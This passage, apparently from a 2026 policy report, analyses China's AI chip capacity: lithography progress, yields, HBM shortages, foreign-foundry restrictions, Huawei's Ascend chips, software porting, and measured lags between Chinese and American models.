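FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the bill, argues that ending service could make Huawei's DUV machines obsolete within a few years, because they need constant maintenance from the engineers who built them. Chinese factories have prepared by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the gray market. Nobody has shown publicly how long the factories could keep the machines accurate enough for 7 nm chips, but output would probably fall well before the machines stopped working.

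ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has an obvious interest in making this argument. The argument is also weaker because Beijing had already decided to replace ASML and required new chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Still, a service ban might make chipmakers more willing to accept a poor domestic machine.

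### China's DUV machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build a Chinese DUV machine since 2002. Its most advanced product is for 90 nm chips and has sold very little. SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no factory has put it to use.

Yuliangsheng, a newer company linked to Huawei, has made faster progress. By September 2025, SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine. On 28 July 2026, Reuters reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE, was producing immersion machines. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* attributes this to one unnamed person. The Information had reported a day earlier that an unidentified Shanghai company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT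 among the first customers.

The new machine reportedly prints "28 nm" features in a single exposure. No immersion machine can print lines narrower than about 36 nm that way, so "28 nm" must be the name of a process rather than a line width. In principle, SMIC could use multiple patterning on the machine to make 7 nm chips, as it does on ASML's machines. But multiple patterning depends on speed and alignment accuracy, and Aishengna hasn't published either. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

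ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Even at 20 a year, Aishengna would need nine years to build 180, the number of DUV machines China imported from 2021 to 2024. Tom's Hardware says many important parts come from Japan, and that delays in getting them limited production to five machines in 2026. The Japanese government could restrict those parts too.

A mediocre Chinese lithography machine could still be useful. Many of a chip's layers have fairly coarse patterns, so SMIC could print those on Chinese machines and save its ASML machines for the finest layers. This might raise its output of 7 nm chips years before a Chinese machine could make them by itself.

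### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters published Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, which reported that Chinese scientists had built an EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people who knew about the project said a team that included former ASML engineers had finished the machine in early 2025. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and was producing EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

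The two people said the main difficulty was the optics. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make them, and the Chinese team couldn't obtain anything equivalent. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand through intermediaries. This is practical for one prototype, but it wouldn't supply enough parts for a production line.

The light source is also difficult to build. ASML's machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off EUV light. ASML gets about 600 watts this way. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by another method. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*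 (Li, 2026) reports that the device was three to five years from mass production.

Power matters because the photoresist needs a certain amount of light. With 15 watts instead of 600, each exposure would take about 40 times as long. A machine that slow could print test patterns, but a factory couldn't make money with it.

Korean experts interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought China's announcements might be meant to persuade Washington and its allies that export controls were pointless. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is similarly skeptical of the announcements. Such skepticism is reasonable for a start-up's product launch, but it fits the Shenzhen prototype less well, because that project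 was secret and its engineers worked under false names.

### How soon

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different things:

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025 | | first working chips around 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | fully Chinese machines by 2030 | pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | large-scale 7 nm production in the mid-2030s | large-scale 5 nm production in the late 2030s |
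| UBS, September 2026 | high-volume production of machines in 2 to 5 years | unlikely within a decade |

AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history. It judges Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed 8 more years to produce a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC needed 11 years to start selling chips made that way, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China. For EUV, it compares the Shenzhen prototype with demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, which gives 2037 to 2039.

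These dates are a starting point because they are modeled on only one company. China could move faster because it knows which approach worked. It can skip xenon, for example, which ASML tried before settling on tin. China also has former ASML employees, a $48 billion state fund that counts lithography among its targets, and AI tools that ASML's engineers didn't have. Chinese companies have already succeeded with other chipmaking equipment. They supplied over 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, and most of that was for older chips and packaging.

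On the other hand, ASML had suppliers such as Zeiss that were already the best in the world, and it worked closely with TSMC, Samsung and Intel for years to make its machines dependable. Chinese toolmakers have weaker suppliers and less experienced customers, who have usually preferred ASML's machines when they could get them. Chinese companies also supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the main types of DUV lithography and have barely started on EUV photoresist.

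The July news slightly favors the earlier dates for DUV, since AI Futures Project made its forecast before Aishengna's production became known, while UBS made its forecast afterward. But the first machines were going to factories for testing, and wafers from those tests would be much better evidence than the number of machines delivered. There is reason for more caution about EUV, because ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China took half as long, counting from early 2025, it would get there in 2034.

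If China has a breakthrough in lithography within the three to five years the AGI-Next panel discussed, it will most likely be a dependable DUV machine. Chinese factories could then make more chips of roughly the kind they already make, while TSMC goes on making better ones with EUV.

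## From wafers to usable AI chips: yield, memory and software

SMIC can print 7 nm chips on the lithography machines it already has, but some of the chips on each wafer don't work. The working chips need fast memory beside them, and an AI lab needs software that makes thousands of them work together at a useful speed. Chinese companies lose output at each step.

### How many chips on a wafer work

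A speck of dust or a misaligned layer can ruin a chip, and a large chip is more likely to have such a defect than a small one. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the yield, the share of chips that work:

Y = e^(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the chip's area in square centimeters, D is the average number of defects per square centimeter, and e is about 2.718. A × D is therefore the average number of defects per chip, and the formula gives the chance that a chip has none.

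Nvidia's Hopper chips cover about 8 cm², and about 64 chips of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is e^(−0.8), or 45%, which gives 29 good chips. At 0.3 defects per cm², the yield is e^(−2.4), or 9%, which gives 6. Tripling the defects thus leaves the factory with about a fifth as many good chips per wafer, while each wafer costs the same to make.

These defect rates are only illustrative, because SMIC doesn't publish its own. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* says SMIC's 7 nm-class process produces substantially fewer working dies per wafer than TSMC's. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a finished chip may contain several.

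Designers can avoid much of the loss by joining smaller dies. About 143 dies of 4 cm² fit on a wafer, and at 0.3 defects per cm², 43 work, enough for 21 two-die chips. The gain comes from testing the dies before joining them, so a defect wastes 4 cm² of silicon instead of 8. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies.

Spare circuits help too. Nvidia's H100 has 144 groups of cores, but Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, so it can use a die with several faulty groups. The table shows how much each method could help:

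| Design | Good chips per wafer at 0.1 defects per cm² | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One 8 cm² die | 29 | 6 |
| Two 4 cm² dies | 48 | 21 |
| One 8 cm² die that can tolerate two defects | 61 | 36 |

The last row is optimistic because some defects hit circuits that have no spare. Still, a factory with three times as many defects won't necessarily have only a fifth of the output.

SMIC is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. This slows improvement too, because engineers who change an early step may wait most of a year to see the result.

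### Memory and packaging

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking eight or more memory chips and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. In a step called advanced packaging, a factory then mounts several stacks next to the processor dies on a base with very fine wiring.

Stacking compounds small failure rates. If each of eight layers has a 98% chance of being good, 85% of the stacks work. At 95% per layer, only 66% do. The 910C has two dies and eight stacks. If the factory attaches each of these ten parts correctly 99% of the time, it loses about one package in ten, along with the good parts inside.

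Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM that the Korean companies made with American technology.

Chinese companies had already stockpiled roughly 11.4 million HBM stacks from Samsung, according to a SemiAnalysis figure in Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for 1.4 million 910Cs. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC despite the export controls, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Those would also be enough for about 1.4 million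 chips. The House Select Committee on China says TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company.

The 910C, China's best-known AI chip, was largely made abroad. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published in September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. SMIC could make replacement dies, but no Chinese company could yet replace the Korean memory in similar quantities.

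The Chinese company closest to doing so is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in the journal *American Affairs*, calls it the only company in mainland China with a well-documented path to producing meaningful quantities of HBM. The article forecasts that most of CXMT's 2026 output will be HBM2 and HBM2E, with a little HBM3, all older than the HBM3E used in the H200. CXMT has had no access to American equipment since January 2025. Another Chinese memory maker, YMTC, was only starting to move into the kind of memory used in HBM.

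Huawei has also designed its own memory with CXMT. One version, HiBL 1.0, supplies up to 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the H200's bandwidth. Using it lets Huawei ship more chips, but those chips are poorly suited to work that depends on memory speed.

### Whether memory or logic was the tighter limit

Memory probably limited Huawei's chip production more than the supply of processor dies did in 2026. Epoch AI calls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the binding near-term constraint on the company's production. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to make Huawei's processor (logic) dies.

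A rough calculation supports them. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies that year, according to people familiar with the matter cited in KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026*. If each wafer yielded 30 good dies, as *Innovation under Pressure* assumes, 1.6 million dies would take 53,000 wafers, less than one month's capacity. Even with only six good dies per wafer, they would take 267,000 wafers, or 37% of the year's capacity.

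But some evidence suggests that logic chips were also in short supply. The House Select Committee on China cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. Two months later, at AGI-Next, Yao Shunyu named production capacity as a main bottleneck. SMIC had less capacity in 2025 than in 2026, and it also had to make Huawei's phone processors. The capacity estimates could be too high, since they rely on outsiders' counts of machines.

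The limits also differed between companies. Biren, Moore Threads and several other Chinese designers can't use TSMC because they are on the Entity List, and in late 2025 SMIC agreed to give them only limited capacity. Huawei had priority at SMIC, so memory was more likely to hold it back. A smaller designer might have had to wait for both SMIC capacity and memory.

### Closing the route through foreign factories

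Chinese designers that weren't on the Entity List could still have some advanced chips made abroad. Since January 2025, a BIS rule on foreign chip factories has presumed that any logic chip made on a 16 nm process or better is a controlled AI chip, which needs a license. The factory could overcome this presumption in three ways, as 이형두 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*:

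- BIS had approved or authorized the chip's designer.
- The factory itself checked that the chip was below the limits.
- A packaging company approved by BIS checked that the finished chip had fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.

Authorized designers had to be headquartered in Taiwan or a close American ally, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, so Chinese companies depended on the two kinds of check. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* gives the transistor limit as 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year and whether the chip contains HBM.

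At the density of TSMC's N6 process, 30 billion transistors take up about 278 square millimeters. Three dies of that size have slightly more silicon than one 800-square-millimeter chip. A Chinese company could therefore set up a front in Southeast Asia, order dies that were each below the limit, and join them later. The House Select Committee on China had already warned BIS about exports of unpackaged dies to designers outside China, which it said had supplied Huawei.

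The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, best known for restricting remote access to chips, also dealt with this problem. Neither check now counts if the designer is in China or has its ultimate parent there, or if the designer is in Malaysia or one of the four other countries the rule lists for their risk of diversion. These designers need a license unless BIS has approved or authorized them, and its approved list contains no mainland Chinese companies.

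TSMC told its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained one, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips if the chips don't use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking customers' parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes. Samsung also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

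The effect on AI chips is hard to estimate because nobody has published how many of them Chinese designers were getting this way. One person with direct knowledge said some designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect. These companies will now need SMIC's capacity. Xiaomi, which was using TSMC's 3 nm process for phone processors in early 2026, might need it too if the rule covers those chips and BIS refuses a license. *Innovation under Pressure* points out that Xiaomi's orders at TSMC had somewhat reduced demand for SMIC's capacity. The rule could therefore make logic chips scarcer in 2027 even for companies that never used a foreign factory.

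### The Ascend compared with the H200

The Ascend figures in this table come from Huawei's specifications and the plans it presented in September 2025:

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Planned or actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2024 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | early 2026 |
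| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | late 2026 |
| Ascend 960 | about 16,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2027 |

According to its specifications, the 910C does about four-fifths as much arithmetic as the H200. Chinese practitioners who spoke to Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100". The 910C's specifications are consistent with that remark, since the H100 has the same TPP as the H200.

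The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C. The House Select Committee on China had described the 910C's successor, which it called the 910D, as a step backward, and took this as a sign that Chinese factories couldn't yet match the 910C at scale. That may be right, but the 950 would be faster for labs that train models with 8-bit floating-point numbers. It can do about 1,000 trillion of these operations a second, while the 910C has to train with 16-bit numbers and can do about 780 trillion.

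Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in full form at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips to work more like one large computer. Together they have about as much computing power as 4,100 H200s. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 smaller linked systems to over 370 customers by September 2026, but doesn't give the number of chips in each.

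In the same month Huawei split the 960 into two versions. The 960DT, meant for training, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the earlier plan (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027. If the 960DT meets its 2025 specifications, Huawei will have a chip with the H200's TPP about a year before the 2028 date in the congressional projections that Graylin and colleagues mention. By then it will be competing with Nvidia's Rubin, which has nearly nine times the TPP. Huawei also admitted that its supply couldn't keep up with demand, so an early launch may not mean many chips.

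### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Chinese output vary widely:

| Source | Year | Estimate or target |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | 507,000 Ascends shipped |
| SemiAnalysis, projection | 2025 | 805,000 Ascends shipped |
| Huawei's reported plan | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends |
| Estimates that reached the White House | 2026 | capacity for "a few million" 910Cs |
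| *Innovation under Pressure* | 2026 | up to 3 million AI chips from all Chinese designers |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei makes under 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips. KrASIA reports that Huawei plans to double production in 2026. If the doubling applied to the 910C, Huawei made about 300,000 of them in 2025. In that case, either most of the Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis counted were other models or its projection was too high.

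The largest estimates seem to leave out memory. *Innovation under Pressure* multiplies 100,000 wafers by 30 good dies to get an upper limit of three million a year. But it also expects Chinese factories to be able to process about 100,000 wafers each month by the end of 2026, which would allow many more than three million logic dies a year. Yet even three million 910Cs would need 24 million HBM stacks, more than twice the number Chinese companies had bought from Samsung.

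Huawei's expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026 also suggests a smaller number. That would be $15,000 per chip for 800,000 chips, a plausible price for a chip somewhat weaker than the H200, but only $4,000 per chip for three million. If the revenue includes complete servers, the number of chips would be even lower.

Measured by TPP, 800,000 910Cs would equal about 630,000 H200s. Huawei's whole plan for 2026 would have added about as much computing power as the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong.

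Huawei's Chinese competitors are smaller. Tom's Hardware reported in *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* that Cambricon, the best known, aimed to make that many, but doubted it could get enough good dies and HBM. The consultant cited by Geopolitechs in December 2025 had expected about 150,000. Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame and MetaX all showed large clusters at a trade fair in Shanghai in July, but that is little evidence of how many they can make.

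Huawei is much stronger in China than its share of world output suggests. Its chairman Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend sales in China had overtaken Nvidia's, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia could legally sell very little there for most of the year, so this owed more to the two governments' policies than to the chips.

Forecasts for 2027 depend mostly on memory. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to rise by a third, to 80,000 wafers a month. If CXMT can't supply enough HBM, many of the extra dies can't be made into finished AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its estimate for 2026 is higher, at just under 4%, because it includes chips that use stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled HBM or slower substitutes. Huawei could therefore fall further behind Nvidia in total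 computing power as it uses up its stocks, even if it designs better chips each year.

### What CUDA does and what a port involves

At AGI-Next, Yao also named the software ecosystem as a main bottleneck. Nvidia's CUDA software includes a programming language, a compiler that turns code into instructions for the chip, and libraries of fast routines, known as kernels, for common operations. Most AI researchers describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the right kernels, and never write CUDA code themselves.

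PyTorch can also use CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software. Engineers can get an ordinary model to run on an Ascend with few changes, but getting it to run fast is much harder. Leading labs write their own kernels for new designs such as DeepSeek's sparse attention and tailor them closely to Nvidia's hardware. An Ascend moves data between its arithmetic units differently, so engineers have to rewrite these kernels instead of just translating them.

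The engineers then have to divide the model among the chips again, because the new chips have different amounts of memory and different links between them. They also have to check the arithmetic, because two kinds of chip can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The resulting differences are usually harmless, but they can look like a bug that will spoil the model weeks later. The surest test is to train the same model on both kinds of chip for a while and compare the results, which uses compute.

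Reliability matters more as the cluster grows. If each chip fails once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every 4.4 hours, and a cluster of 50,000 has one about every 53 minutes. A failure usually stops the whole training run, and the lab restarts it from the last saved copy. If each restart takes 20 minutes, the smaller cluster loses about 8% of its time and the larger one more than a third. Labs can reduce the loss with spare chips and faster restarts, but that requires writing and testing more software.

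If a lab gets 40% of full speed from H200s but only 25% from 910Cs, it needs about twice as many 910Cs as H200s to do the same training in the same time, even though a 910C's TPP is four-fifths of an H200's.

Outside programmers have been finding and fixing problems in Nvidia's CUDA software for nearly two decades. Huawei said in September that 5,270 developers a month were active in its AI chip ecosystem. Nvidia reports millions of developers, but it counts registrations, which produce a much larger number than monthly activity. Because Huawei's community is small, each lab using its chips has to solve more problems itself.

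This disadvantage may shrink, because a lab that has written a good kernel can reuse it, and Chinese labs publish much of their code. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport quoted by MEXC, says "the real nightmare scenario" for Nvidia is Chinese companies building open software that works well on many kinds of chip. Such software would also weaken Washington's argument that selling the H200 keeps Chinese developers tied to Nvidia.

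### DeepSeek's difficulties and the successes of 2026

DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies while building its new main model in 2025. The results fell short, and it switched to Nvidia chips for some of the work, according to people familiar with the project cited by MEXC. The sources didn't say what had gone wrong. One likely difficulty is that DeepSeek trains mostly in an 8-bit format that Huawei's 910C doesn't support. Slow kernels or frequent failures could also have contributed.

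The report relies on unnamed people, but it is fairly strong evidence that training on Chinese chips was hard in 2025. DeepSeek's engineers are known for getting the most out of limited hardware, and the company had political reasons to make Huawei's chips work. Most other labs would probably have found it at least as difficult. But DeepSeek moved only some of the work to Nvidia chips, so the Chinese chips may have been good enough for the rest.

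Other companies did better in 2026. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips and, according to Graylin and colleagues, Zhipu trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascends. Zhipu is on the Entity List, so it had more reason than most to accept the extra work.

These models show that Chinese companies can train large models on Chinese chips, but not that a lab with a choice would do so. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects Moonshot to keep its main training runs on Nvidia as long as it can get thousands of Blackwell chips, because the software is mature and researchers get more done with it. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba will move that work only if the Ascend 950 proves fast and reliable over long runs, or if Nvidia chips become too hard or too risky to get. The November restrictions on renting abroad make the second condition much more likely than it was when he wrote.

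### Why inference moves first

Inference, which means running a finished model, is easier to move to a new chip than training. Each copy of the model can run on a few dozen chips or fewer, so a failure briefly interrupts some users instead of stopping thousands of chips, as it can in training. Inference also uses fewer kinds of operation, because the chips don't have to calculate updates to the model's parameters. Engineers can check that the model works on the new chip by comparing its answers with those from an Nvidia chip. A company that serves the same model to millions of people for months also benefits more from the work of moving it than a lab that changes its design every week.

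Companies can also move inference to Ascends gradually, starting with 5% of their users' requests and increasing the share if all goes well, but they can't easily move 5% of a training run. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to start with inference and continue with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and spare capacity. Beijing's July plan also pushed companies to start with inference, since it would have reserved H200s for training and required Chinese processors for inference.

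The shortage of HBM works against this, because the speed at which a model writes an answer depends heavily on memory bandwidth. LongCat 2.0 uses 48 billion parameters for each token. At one byte per parameter, reading them takes 10 milliseconds at the H200's bandwidth and 30 milliseconds at the 950PR's. A real system spreads the reading over many chips and shares it among many users, but it still needs about three times as many 950PRs as H200s for the same total bandwidth.

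Huawei makes two versions of each chip, which partly eases its shortage of fast memory. Before a model writes an answer, it processes the user's question and any accompanying documents. It can process all those tokens at the same time, so this step depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. Huawei designed the 950PR for this step and gave it cheaper memory, which leaves more of the fast memory for the 950DT, designed for training and for writing answers.

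Even so, Chinese chips can be the easier choice for inference without being cheaper. Graylin says that linking many weak chips is an expensive but workable way to speed up training, but does much less to lower the cost of each token a model produces. Alibaba might free some Nvidia chips for Lin's former team by moving its customers to Ascends, but it would need more chips, electricity and engineering time to do so.

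## Did the gap widen in 2026, and how much do chips explain?

In January 2026 Tang Jie told the AGI-Next audience that the gap with the United States might still be widening. Lin Junyang gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the field in three to five years. Lin's estimate can't be tested before 2029, but Tang's remark is easier to check because several groups spent the year measuring how far behind Chinese models were.

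### What a lag in months means

The usual way to measure the gap is to give the same tests to models from both countries and find the American model whose score the Chinese one matches. The lag is the time between their release dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. The model scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, a lag of eight months, Digital Today reports.

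Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score and calculates, for each day, how long ago the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. This lag grows daily until a Chinese lab releases a better model. If a Chinese model is four months behind on its release day and no Chinese lab improves on it for six months, the lag rises to ten months and averages seven over that period.

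All these methods can understate the lag because outsiders can usually test only released models. Some American labs were slowing their releases because of security risks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If an American lab withholds a finished model for three months while a Chinese lab releases its own immediately, the measured lag is three months too short.

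Labs can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), shows a similar pattern. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished one that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 78%. Tuning may not explain all of the wider gap, because the private test was also harder and so separated the models more.

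### The measurements in 2026

The scores in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models since 2023 show that China's lag grew from about four months in late July 2025 to about nine months when the AGI-Next speakers met in January 2026. By then, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. Over the same half-year, the American lead on Epoch AI's scale grew from about 2 points to nearly 9. An Epoch AI estimate that circulated in January put the lag at about four months, down from seven. Those numbers probably come from the same comparison, but there seven months is the average for the whole period and four is the smallest gap.

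Tang's suspicion therefore fits the months before he spoke, although the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's error range for one of the best Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 of July 2025, is 141.9 to 148.4. If the model's true score were at the top of that range, the January lag would shrink to about five months.

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's May estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the end of that month, Epoch AI found a shorter lag, with the best open models an average of four months behind closed ones since January. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries. But the average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as at the start of the year. Epoch AI may have revised its scores or counted the months differently, so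 the apparent fall from nine months to four is not solid evidence that Chinese models are catching up.

In June Zhipu released GLM-5.2, and three evaluators measured it. Besides CAISI, they were the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, who used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Their results for this one model range from 3.4 months to about 7:

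| Evaluator | What the tests covered | American model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | general ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, divided opinion much more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and other interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

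A week after the release, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into an attack, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that K3 overall was four months or more behind, and guessed six. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that American models were improving faster, so the same number of months represented a larger difference in ability.

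Zhipu followed with GLM-5.3 in August. In Zhipu's own published results, the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known software flaws. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from 16 October that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind American models in cybersecurity. That places the August model at the American level of January or February, about where CAISI had already placed the older GLM-5.2.

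The shortest lag in any of these comparisons was 2.2 months, which yaroslavvb calculated for DeepSeek V4 Pro from Artificial Analysis scores. CAISI had put the same model eight months behind.

A mixture of such results can't show a trend, because the tests, models and counting rules differed. Results from the same evaluator are safer to compare. CAISI's estimate of the general lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in the summer of 2026. On Artificial Analysis scores, the lag was nearly ten months at the end of 2024 and two to three and a half months in 2026.

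None of these series shows the gap widening during 2026, and two show it narrowing. Unreleased American models could change that finding. AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April. K3's failures suggest that matching it was still difficult in July.

Chinese labs followed quickly, as Yao Shunyu had said they would. But Lin had been answering a question about who would lead, and a lab can follow three months behind for five years without ever leading.

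### Why the lag is short when chips are scarce

If compute alone decided how good a model is, the lag would be much longer. Suppose a leading lab's computing power triples every year, somewhat slower than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. A lab with a tenth as much then has what the leader had about 25 months earlier:

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.10 years

The lags measured in 2026 were between about two and nine months, so something made up for most of the missing compute. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models point the same way:

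| Model | Released | Operations in training | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |

GPT-5 took about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 5 points higher. Grok 4 took about 120 times as much and scored only 2.3 points higher. Epoch AI labels its figures for both American models speculative, and none of the figures include compute used for experiments. Moonshot also had a few more months to learn from what others had published. Even so, the American models' lead clearly wasn't proportional to their extra compute. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, found it "surprising" that closed models hadn't pulled further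 ahead, in a passage quoted by 4o4-ai.

Efficiency is part of the explanation. In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 李 (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as K2's did. That improvement would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to a fourfold one if American labs didn't improve their methods, but they were improving them too.

Chinese labs also had more good chips than the controls were supposed to allow. In the summer, their most advanced models still relied largely on Blackwell chips rented abroad. Smugglers were bringing other chips into China, and Huawei was still using up foreign memory and processor dies. The short lag of 2026 is therefore poor evidence that Chinese labs could keep up using only Chinese chips.

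### Distillation and the American accusation

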